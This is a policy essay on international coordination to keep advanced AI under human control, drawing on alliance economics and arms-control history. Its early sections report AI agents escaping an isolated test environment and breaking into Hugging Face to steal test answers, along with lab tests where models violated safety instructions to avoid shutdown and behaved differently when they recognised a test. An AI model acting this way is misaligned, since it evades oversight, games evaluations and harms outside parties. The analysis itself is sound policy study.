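# How States and Armed Forces Could Coordinate to Keep Advanced AI Under Human Control

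## The AI control problem and the states that might act on it

The AI control problem is how to keep highly capable AI systems doing what people intend, and open to correction or shutdown when they do something else. Computer scientists raised it first. Governments have since taken it up as a matter of foreign and defence policy, because a few companies in two countries build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose models (known as frontier AI), while a failure could cause harm anywhere. Armed forces, alliances, the United Nations or a group of states formed for the purpose could organise a joint response. It is less clear who would start one and who would pay for it, and in particular whether the largest states would lead or smaller ones would have to.

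Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. If a system misbehaves and its operator switches it off, that is an ordinary fault. The extreme case involves superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, because such a system might foresee and block any attempt to stop it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people can lose control well short of that point. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so they focus more on outcomes, such as a dependable food supply, than on the machine. By this definition, AI could disrupt a society badly enough for its people to lose control without any AI gaining it. Their definition is richer, but the narrower one suits diplomacy better because an inspector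 can find out whether a company is able to shut a system down, and can hardly find out whether humanity is still achieving its goals.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee control in even the narrow sense. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a forty-member panel that the General Assembly created in 2025, concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. It also notes that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still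 has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The percentage is one man's judgement, and some readers took his whole post for marketing. His admission about the plan deserves more weight, because a panel with no commercial interest had reached a similar view of existing methods two months earlier.

### Three meanings of "control"

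Diplomats use "control" to mean at least three things. The first is control over an AI system. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used the word this way in February 2026 when he told a summit in New Delhi that the scientific panel would "make human control a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). The second is control over force, the subject of the long-running talks on autonomous weapons. Five months earlier, Guterres had urged states to preserve human control in every use of force and to leave any decision on nuclear weapons to people, according to the United Nations account of a Security Council meeting. The third is political control, meaning a say in who owns the technology and who decides about it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had this in mind when he told the Security Council in September 2026 that "the most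 important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

A measure can secure any one of these without securing the others. If a company invents a shutdown mechanism that works every time, it has control over the system. But an army that licenses the model could still let it choose targets without anyone reviewing its choices. The model would stop if ordered to, but no one would be giving the order. The company would also still own the model and could cut off a foreign customer.

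If every nuclear-armed state made a binding commitment to keep the launch decision with a human, that would strengthen human control over force. The commitment would not apply to a model being tested in a commercial laboratory, where no weapon or soldier is involved, and it would not change who owns AI systems.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, are an example of political control. A government that runs such a model on its own machines can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot revoke its access. But as the United Nations panel observed, users can also retrain an open-weight model until its safeguards weaken or vanish, and the developer can neither watch for misuse nor step in. The arrangement that makes the government independent of a foreign company therefore also removes a means of correction. It doesn't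 prevent the government from putting the model into a weapon, either. Two states can therefore sign a text in favour of "human control" while agreeing on very little.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful public model, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes what happened, based on OpenAI's own disclosure. The company had left off the guardrails that normally limit such behaviour and had isolated the models from the internet. AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with whatever tools they have) running on these models got out of the test environment anyway. They correctly inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held the answers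 to the test, and they broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI said all the evidence indicated that the agents were narrowly aiming to find a solution to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but staff had found no tampering with public models. The company had told law enforcement and did not know whose agents were responsible. To reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, staff first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

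OpenAI came forward publicly on 21 July. It had also detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face, which had contained it by then. OpenAI published a technical report a month later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents had also got into the systems of other outside parties.

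The incident crossed institutional borders. OpenAI designed the test and set its limits, but the damage fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part and did not know the test was running. Hugging Face's quickest help came from a model built in a rival country. For five days, readers of its notice could not tell whether the attacker was a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an experiment. That ambiguity should probably worry a defence ministry more than the stolen test answers, because a government might have blamed the wrong state if the target had been a power grid during a crisis.

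Whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on who was expected to stop the agents. They acted outside human direction, and OpenAI did not stop them in time. Hugging Face did, so a developer lost control of a test, an outsider restored it, and the harm stayed small. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, goes further than these facts support in declaring that the companies "have already lost control of their products" (*Statement*, 2026). But the incident was not isolated. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases across ten test runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

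### Why one state cannot solve it alone

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council in September 2026 that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone". That claim seems open to challenge. In 2025, according to the panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. An American law could therefore cover most of the hazard, and an agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all of it.

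Even if most developers avoid a catastrophic failure, a single failure can harm everyone. If five developers each had a 2% chance of such a failure per year, a figure invented for illustration, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer stopped, the chance would fall to about 7.8%. The state that stopped it would bear all the losses from stopping but remove less than a fifth of the risk to itself and everyone else. Real failures would not be independent, because laboratories share methods and make the same mistakes, but the basic problem would remain.

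The sum also assumes that the other four carry on as before, and they may speed up. If Washington holds back its companies while Beijing does not, Chinese developers may take the lead, and officials in Beijing can reason the same way about Washington. How much this should count against restraint depends on whether the next generation of systems will be controllable, which neither government can tell. If it is, the leader gains economic and military advantages that the other state has given up for little. If it is not, the leader has an accident instead. A government that expected to lose control of the systems would have good reason to restrain its own laboratories whatever its rival did, so the argument from rivalry is weaker than its popularity suggests. It still has force for officials who are unsure, as nearly all of them are at present.

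The states are failing to supply what economists call a public good, which is a benefit that nobody can exclude anyone else from and that one user does not use up. Avoiding a worldwide AI catastrophe fits the definition because Brazil would be no less safe if Japan were safe too, and no one could reserve the safety for those who had paid. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 units and brings each of ten states a benefit of 3. Together they would gain 30, but a state that paid for the measure alone would lose 7 while each of the others gained 3. Each state therefore does best by waiting for another to pay, even if none of them is acting in bad faith.

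A state can keep its methods of controlling AI secret even though other states also benefit from that control. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the US administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. A government can have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping attackers from studying the defence. But a secret method makes systems safer only if their builders know it, and a foreign laboratory without it can still have an accident that the method could have prevented.

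### Who could act, and with what

Defence establishments, meaning a state's armed forces, defence ministry and military intelligence services, command force, secret information and large budgets. They also have influence as customers, and Tucker describes technology firms pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. But they mostly do not have the models. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and according to the United Nations panel, those firms largely design their own safety tests, while government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Companies therefore control the models and could slow development immediately. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have called for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), but a company that slows alone is in the same position as a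 state that does. Its motives also invite suspicion. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urges governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing.

An alliance such as NATO has standing staffs, common technical standards and members who already plan together, which would save years of preparation, but it has no authority over rivals outside it. The UN Security Council can in principle issue orders that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* adds that the permanent membership still reflects 1945 and that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. The General Assembly includes every member state but can mostly only make recommendations.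 Its scientific panel supplies evidence, but its mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy. An ad hoc coalition avoids the veto by including only willing states, as Finland and Norway did when they led 22 countries in a declaration on human control in September 2026. Such a coalition can act within weeks, but the states whose cooperation matters most can ignore it.

A coalition's influence depends on which states are in it. A great power here means the United States or China, which have the leading AI industries and the widest military reach. A middle power has substantial economic, diplomatic or technical influence but cannot match either great power on its own. A small state adds very little to a coalition's total resources.

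Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what makes a state a middle power. Some go by military strength, others by regional influence or behavior in multilateral bodies, and some accept a state's description of itself. Writers on AI often mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in their sample. They prefer to count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can use its market, regional influence or laws to affect how companies deploy models. Such a state must govern models built by foreign companies that it can neither license nor tax. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in their study legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

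The test also needs a threshold, which is taken from a Californian law that counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put them below this threshold. One large training run could move France above it. Britain is also hard to classify, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its owner is in California.

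Size is also a poor guide to the influence of smaller states, because it depends on which resource one counts. The Netherlands would add little money or few troops to a coalition that already included the United States, but it is home to ASML, which has at least 80% of the world market for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Most countries have nothing comparable to bargain with. The panel cites a UN count that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

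## Why large states often pay more, and when they do not

A country whose contribution barely changes the result of a joint effort has little reason to contribute. In the 1960s, many Americans complained that the smaller members of NATO were not paying their way. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, used this reasoning to explain the pattern without attributing it to bad faith. Most arguments about sharing the cost of security still start from their article, although later tests support only part of it.

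### The theory of 1966

Olson and Zeckhauser model an alliance's defence as a public good. If the alliance deters a common enemy, every member is safer, and protecting one more member usually costs the others little. They assume that each government chooses its military spending in its own national interest and takes its allies' spending as given. They also assume that a unit of defence costs every member the same, and that armed forces provide no benefits beyond those all members share.

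Under these assumptions, a government buys defence until its own benefit from one more unit equals the cost. It ignores the benefit to its allies, so the alliance ends up with too little defence.

The article uses two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, to show why large members pay more. They have the same income per person and the same tastes, but Big Atlantis has twice the population. Suppose it also spends twice as much on defence, in proportion to its size. Both countries benefit from the same total defence, but an extra unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people there. The unit costs both countries the same, so they cannot both be satisfied with what they are spending. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, and the burden shifts towards Big Atlantis. In the simplest version of the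 model, which ignores how spending on defence leaves a country with less for everything else, Little Atlantis buys no defence.

A state is "large" here if it places a high absolute value on the shared good. National income is usually a fair guide to this, but a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a richer one far away.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that the small state usually had the advantage in bargaining over how much each ally should contribute. The large state would lose more by withholding its contribution than the small state would, and it could win only a small addition from its ally. It also could not easily threaten to abandon the ally, because that would help their common enemy.

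They tested the theory using 1964 data on fourteen NATO members. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.490, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The result depends heavily on a few countries, though. Recalculated from the same table without the United States, the correlation is about 0.36, which is not significant for thirteen countries. Without Luxembourg as well, it is about 0.19. Leaving out Portugal alone, which had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, at 7.7%, raises the correlation to about 0.73. Much of Portugal's spending probably had little to do with the shared good, because it was then fighting an independence movement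 in Angola, a purpose unrelated to NATO's.

Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for two exceptions. The first is all-out war or extreme insecurity, when a country might not cut its own effort even if an ally does more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American mobilisation added to Allied strength. The second is when members agree to split the cost of every additional unit by fixed percentages. NATO did this for shared pipelines and supply depots, and the smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income than the big ones, partly because the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the host country's property. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that lecturing small allies about fairness is likely to fail, and that alliances would do better to change what each member gains by paying.

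### Three ways that efforts combine

In that model the members' contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that they can combine in other ways. The level of a summation good depends on the total effort. The level of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort, as when landowners each build a section of sea wall and the water comes in over the lowest one. The level of a best-shot good depends only on the greatest effort. If one laboratory finds a cure and publishes it, a weaker attempt elsewhere adds nothing.

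The economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems along similar lines in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful effort, eradicating smallpox required success in every country, and limiting climate change depends on everyone's combined emissions. Barrett also treated mutual restraint as a separate problem, in which states contribute by not doing something.

A small example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose two states each get a benefit of v·ln(Q) from a quantity Q of protection, where ln is the natural logarithm and v measures how much the state values protection. Each further unit is worth less than the one before, and at level Q one more unit is worth about v/Q. Each unit costs 1. Let v be 8 for the large state and 2 for the small one.

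If the two states' efforts add together, the large state buys protection until 8/Q equals 1, at 8 units. Another unit would then be worth only 0.25 to the small state, so it buys none. Together, the two states value an extra unit at 10/Q, so the efficient level is 10 units. The large state receives 80% of the benefit and pays the whole cost.

If only the lower effort counts, neither state gains by exceeding the other. The small state wants no more than 2 units, so the large state also stops at 2, although it would like far more. They could even get stuck below 2, since neither would gain by raising its effort alone. Raising the level by one now takes one unit from each state, or 2 in total, so the efficient level is 5 units, where 10/Q equals 2.

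The large state can do better than accept protection of 2. Taking the small state's 2 units as given, it can pay for more units in both countries until 8/Q equals 2, which raises protection to 4. It spends 6 in all and is still about 1.5 better off, while the small state gains about 1.4 at no extra cost. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) reach a related result in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*. When players do not know each other's costs, making it cheaper for even one of them to contribute benefits them all.

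But a small state that expects the subsidy may withhold its own 2 units. The large state would still find it worthwhile to pay for everything up to level 4 in both countries, at a cost of 8, but it would end up about 0.5 worse off than at the original level of 2. It would therefore want to pay only for effort beyond what the small state would have made without the subsidy, and the small state has an incentive to understate that amount.

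If only the greatest effort counts, the large state supplies 8 units and the small state none, just as when efforts add up. The efficient level is again 10, with one state supplying all of it. But the outcome is less predictable if the states are closer in size. If the second state's v were 7, either state could end up supplying all the effort, and each would much prefer that the other did, so both might wait.

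People in experiments behave roughly as this reasoning suggests. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute in sequence. Free riding was least common when the lowest contribution set the level of the public good and most common when the highest did.

### Sorting the tasks of AI control

Alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, is close to a best-shot good if the researchers share it openly, because once one team publishes a reliable method, developers everywhere can copy it. But nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so ten independent teams have a better chance than one, and someone also has to check the winning result. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) calls such in-between cases "better-shot" goods and the corresponding softer version of the weakest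 link "weaker-link" goods, and says that suitable institutions can increase cooperation in both.

A published method also protects people only where developers use it, and the least careful developer may leave it out if it makes a model slower or more expensive. A country that pays for the discovery cannot adopt the method on everyone else's behalf.

Keeping every state from building an uncontrolled system is largely a weakest-link task, because one failure may be enough for a catastrophe. Restraint by one developer still lowers the combined risk somewhat, but the reduction can be small if another developer is reckless. For example, one of five developers might have a 50% chance of failure per year and the others 2% each. Stopping the other four would then lower the combined risk only from about 54% to 50%.

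The weak link is also in a different place than it was with smallpox, which could survive in a poor country with few clinics. A country without advanced chips or AI laboratories would comply with a ban on building superintelligence without changing anything. For now, the weak link is in the United States or China, or possibly in a third state that hosts very large data centres.

This undermines the idea that a large state can buy the cooperation it needs. Olson and Zeckhauser saw no reason for the cost of defence to rise systematically with how much a country values it. The cost of restraint in AI plausibly does rise in this way, because the state with the most to protect also has the leading industry to hold back. Suppose that in the weakest-link example each unit of restraint costs the large state 5. The large state then wants only 8/5, or 1.6 units, and becomes the weakest link. Even if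 the small state offered the full value it placed on further restraint, protection would rise only to about 1.7.

However, much of that cost of 5 may be the advantage that the large state expects a rival to gain while the large state holds back. If the rival held back too, that part would disappear, and with the cost back at 1, the large state would again want 8 units. A reciprocal agreement between the leading states could therefore achieve what no payment from smaller states could, if each believed the other was complying.

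Uncertainty about how much caution is enough makes matters worse. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports laboratory games in which a group benefited only if its contributions reached a threshold that the players did not know exactly. The uncertainty did more damage under the weakest-link rule than when contributions added up, because nobody could make up for one low contributor. Laboratory games are limited evidence about diplomacy, but governments deciding how safe an AI system must be also face an unknown threshold.

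Monitoring is mostly a summation task, since each country's information adds to what the others have. One country's customs records may reveal where advanced chips went, another's satellites may spot a new data centre, and a third may report an incident the others have not seen. The theory implies that large intelligence services will provide most of this information and small states will rely on them. But if inspectors cannot enter a site, better reporting elsewhere does not reveal what is running inside, so monitoring is also a weakest-link task where it depends on access to sites.

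Secret research is harder to classify. The method is not a public good, but the accidents it prevents at home might also have harmed other countries. Foreign laboratories cannot use the method, so the world's gain depends on how much of the total hazard lies in the country that holds the secret.

Secrecy might even increase the amount of research, because a government will pay more readily for something that also gives it an advantage. Olson and Zeckhauser similarly argued that distrust among allies can lead them to maintain larger forces, which gives the alliance greater numbers but worse coordination. But two rivals working in secret may pay for the same discovery twice, and outsiders cannot check whether either method works. The case for openness is strongest for methods that a foreign developer would readily use and that would help an attacker little.

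### What later tests found

The correlation that supported the original theory weakened between 1960 and 1975. Plümper and Neumayer's *Free-Riding in Alliances* reports that the economists Todd Sandler and John Forbes calculated it as 0.319 for 1960 and 0.099 for 1975. Olson and Zeckhauser had found 0.635 for 1960 using other data, so the size of the initial correlation depends on the data used.

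Sandler and Forbes explained the decline by arguing that military spending buys several things at once, an idea known as the joint-product model. Nuclear deterrence comes close to a pure public good. In 1967, however, NATO adopted a flexible response strategy, which relied more on conventional forces. A division guarding one ally's territory cannot guard another's at the same time. Some spending, such as Portugal's in Angola, benefits only the country that pays for it. A member has less reason to let others pay when it keeps more of the benefit for itself.

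Plümper and Neumayer are sceptical of this account. They argue that weapons which protect the United States may also make its promise to defend others more believable, because keeping the promise becomes less dangerous. They also make a more basic objection to the original test, that a high American share does not show that Denmark is free riding. The United States has military interests all over the world and would outspend Denmark even if NATO did not exist.

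They therefore studied how fast twelve of the smaller allies increased their spending between 1956 and 1988. For each ally, they estimated its response to growth in American spending and its response to Soviet spending in years when Soviet spending grew faster, then added the two. An ally that fully matched either superpower would score 1, and they counted any lower score as free riding. Only Portugal clearly scored at least 1, and the result for West Germany was uncertain in one of their further checks.

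The size of an ally's economy made no detectable difference. In the study's estimates, Britain, one of the largest economies in the group, had the lowest score, at about −0.36, while Norway scored about 0.51. With Portugal excluded, allies whose capitals were farther from Moscow tended to free ride more. Turkey does not fit that pattern well, since it bordered the Soviet Union and scored about −0.19. Twelve countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and a country that started from a very low level could earn a good score just by keeping pace. Still, the results seriously challenge the view that free riding follows economic size alone.

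Evidence from other alliances is similar. Research by Josh Alley, summarised by Statecraft Lab (2021), finds that free riding based on economic weight is unusual. *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* (E-International Relations) describes the evidence linking size to defence spending as "mixed at best".

The theory still has some support. *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future* (Runje and Kotarski, 2026) reviews some studies that find poorer NATO members exploiting richer ones again since 2004 or 2010. The paper's own analysis of 1990 to 2019 shows that an ally's military spending rises as its economy grows. This result is weaker than it may seem, because spending can rise with income without taking up a larger share of it.

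Free riding also varies with what the money buys. *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024) found it strongest for equipment, weaker for operations and maintenance, and weakest for personnel. One plausible reason is that an ally's aircraft can help defend its neighbours, while the wages it pays its soldiers mostly benefit the ally itself.

### Who pays in NATO now

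In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO members set a target of spending 2% of GDP on defence. At The Hague in 2025 they raised it to 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. Spain obtained an exemption, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

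NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) expects five members' defence spending to reach 3.5% of GDP this year. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, gives the estimates by country: Lithuania is at 5.33%, Estonia at 5.11%, Latvia at 4.92%, Poland at 4.68% and Greece at 3.65%. The United States is above 3% but below all five, and Slovenia is last at 1.61%.

The United States still pays the most in absolute terms. ICDS puts US spending for 2026 at $850 billion, compared with about $634 billion for Canada and the European members together. But the American share of the total fell from 64% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW.

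The simple theory does not explain Lithuania's defence spending well. Under that theory, Lithuania should buy almost nothing and rely on the United States, because its whole defence budget barely changes the NATO total. The joint-product model explains the spending better, because Lithuanian troops protect the country's border in a way that American ships in the Pacific do not. Greece's spending probably also reflects its long quarrel with Turkey, a fellow NATO member.

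Small allies may also doubt that the large one will come to their aid. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that a threat to abandon an ally would rarely be believable, but Donald Trump has openly made one. Runje and Kotarski quote him as saying, "If you don't pay up, I'm not going to protect you". An ally that takes this threat seriously can no longer assume that the United States will protect it even if it doesn't pay.

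The effect of such threats is hard to separate from the effect of the war in Ukraine. The timing suggests that the war mattered more than the spending target. According to CSIS, three members met the target of 2% of GDP when NATO adopted it in 2014, and only seven did eight years later. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and between 2022 and 2025 the European members and Canada increased their spending by an estimated 54% after inflation. Early estimates showed every member with armed forces reaching 2% in 2025, but ICDS reports that revised figures put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below it.

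### What carries over to AI

The small states that spend heavily on defence are protecting their own territory against a threat next door. Some spending on AI risk also mostly benefits the country that pays for it, such as training a team to respond to attacks by AI agents or making the power grid harder to break into. Small and middle powers will probably pay for such work without much persuasion, and the most exposed may pay more, relative to income, than the United States. But a small state cannot secure its own territory separately against a worldwide loss of control, so the motive that raised Baltic defence budgets is largely missing for that risk.

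Large states have stronger reasons to fund alignment research because they host the companies that need it and their armies need systems that follow orders. These private benefits should make the research less scarce than the pure theory implies, especially when it also makes products more useful. Research that brings its sponsor no advantage, such as testing whether a profitable line of development should stop or checking a rival's published method, is more likely to be underfunded. A middle power could help substantially by funding this work with modest sums, particularly if the United States and China are each waiting for the other to pay.

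The expectation that large states will lead is weakest when it comes to restraint. They value safety highly but also have the most to give up, and neither the United States nor China can achieve safety alone. Smaller states can set an example or help with verification, but they cannot compensate either country for falling behind.

For tasks that cost money, splitting each additional expense in fixed proportions could help, as it did with NATO's pipelines. In the worked example, if the large state paid 80% of every unit and the small state 20%, both would choose the efficient level of 10 when efforts add up, and 5 under the weakest-link rule. NATO members still fund its common budget by formula. CSIS puts the American share of this €4.6 billion fund at about 14.9%, far below the American share of overall military spending, though the fund is well under 1% of what the members spend nationally.

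Matching each state's share to how much it values the result is difficult because a state that admits to valuing it highly will pay more. *Defence burden sharing in Europe*, from the Dutch research institute HCSS, describes an attempt to avoid this problem in NATO by using GDP and distance from Moscow instead of each country's stated preferences. For AI, GDP is available, but there is no equivalent of distance from Moscow. Governments disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and one that sincerely thinks the danger is small will look the same as one that is trying to pay less.

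## Who started earlier arms control agreements

A state can lead a joint effort by paying for it, proposing an agreement, drafting the text, or enforcing the rules once others have signed. In arms control, different states have often done these things for the same agreement, so it is often unclear whether large or small states led. In 1968, for example, Norway agreed to host a large array of seismometers that could detect nuclear tests, and according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the United States financed it.

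In *Political leadership and regime formation*, the political scientist Oran Young (1991) distinguished three kinds of leader by the source of their influence. A structural leader turns material power into bargaining leverage, for instance by offering aid or threatening to cut off trade. An entrepreneurial leader finds wording that rivals can accept and puts a deal together. An intellectual leader changes how the others understand the problem. Young thought that much of the work of reaching an agreement happened through the interaction of different kinds of leadership.

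Small states have little structural power, so they have to rely on ideas and negotiating skill. *Leadership Styles and International Agenda-Setting* (2025) examined how Canada, Sweden and Denmark promoted the principle that states must protect people from mass atrocities. The three countries mostly led by setting up forums where others could develop the idea, then taking the results to the United Nations.

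| Attempt | Who pressed first | Time to signature | Who joined | Main holders outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | United States, 1946 | Never signed | Nobody | Soviet Union refused |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | India, 1954 | 9 years | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and most other states | France, China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ireland, 1958 | 10 years | 55 states on the first day, about 190 now | India, Israel, Pakistan; France and China until 1992; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
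| First US-Soviet arms limits, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union, 1968 | 4 years | The same two | Britain, France, China |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Sweden, through an expert group, 1976 | 20 years | Most states, but not yet in force | United States, China and Israel have not ratified; Russia withdrew its ratification; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Canada, 1996 | 14 months | 122 first signatories | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
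| Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 | Norway, 2007 | 22 months | 94 first signatories | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Norway, Mexico and Austria, 2013–14 | About 4½ years | 75 parties and 26 further signatories | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### Ireland and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1958 Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, began a campaign at the UN General Assembly to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. He proposed that the nuclear powers stop supplying the weapons to other states, which in return would not make them. American diplomats opposed the idea at first, according to *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*, a news report on declassified US papers. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* explains that the United States was considering ways to share nuclear weapons within NATO to reassure allies who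 doubted its protection. Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on one paragraph, which acknowledged that more nuclear-armed states would endanger peace. It passed 37 to 0, with 44 abstentions.

Aiken returned to the subject every year, and in 1961 the new Kennedy administration supported him and overcame the reluctance of several NATO governments. The Irish delegate Seán Ronan (1961), in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, described how his colleagues won support for the resolution. They gave copies of their draft to governments in both blocs. To satisfy the Soviet Union, they moved a reference to inspection from the operative text to the preamble. France would have abstained in a vote, so they persuaded the French delegation to let the resolution pass by acclamation. Ireland showed skilful entrepreneurial leadership, though it accepted weaker language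 on inspection to secure unanimity.

Ireland then deliberately left the drafting to others. Aiken suggested that experts from the nuclear powers write the agreement and that other states join afterwards. On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted a draft to a disarmament committee they co-chaired in Geneva, as President Johnson (1967) announced in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*. An American *Memorandum of Conversations* (1967), written two weeks earlier, lists the changes that Soviet negotiators wanted before submitting the draft. They preferred a clause requiring the nuclear powers' approval for any amendment. By drafting the treaty, the superpowers gained lasting control over its contents, which Ireland never had.

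It is hard to say how much Ireland changed the outcome. Gibbons (2021) points out that the superpowers began drafting only in the mid-1960s, after weighing the risks of proliferation themselves. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Moscow was determined to keep West Germany from getting one. The superpowers would probably have wanted a similar treaty without Aiken. But the exchange he proposed in 1958 became its core, and by the time drafting began every UN member had accepted the principle. The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Disarmament* notes that Ireland was the first country invited to sign.

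Great powers have also done most of the enforcing. In *The Nuclear Club*, Hunt lists sanctions, cyberattacks, missile strikes and assassinations among the ways the United States has tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2015) compare the nonproliferation regime to a cartel, in which the superpowers collude to coerce states that stay outside an agreement and could undermine it. They argue that the superpowers can sustain this coercion only if most states comply willingly, which gives small states collectively some influence even over enforcement.

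Only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons besides the five powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (The Irish Times, *Nuclear threat is more real than at any time*, 2025). Coe and Vaynman conclude that the non-proliferation regime substantially reduced the spread of these weapons. Hunt agrees that it has mostly met its main goal, but thinks it did so by preserving a hierarchy among nations and pushing violence onto the developing world.

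### Sweden and the test ban

Sweden worked on verification, or how parties check that others keep an agreement, long before there was an agreement to end nuclear testing. Its defence research institute suggested that seismologists from different countries study together how to detect nuclear explosions, according to the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the monitoring network today. Console's *The GSE Story* dates two Swedish working papers to March 1976 and the decision to create the Group of Scientific Experts to that July. Sweden chaired the group from the start. In Young's terms this was intellectual leadership, because governments could not seriously negotiate an end to testing until they agreed on what a network of instruments could detect.

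American spending in Norway also helped. According to PRIO, researchers compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had missed none of the tests.

India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, and the treaty opened for signature in 1996. By 2006 its monitoring system had more than 300 stations in some 90 countries, according to Dahlman's *The CTBT*. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. ENN's *Seismology in the service of peace* reported about seven years ago that eight of them had not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

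Dahlman, a Swede who had chaired the expert group for years, argued that the treaty had still created a valuable norm against testing. But some of that restraint came before the treaty, since the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992.

### Bans without the main holders

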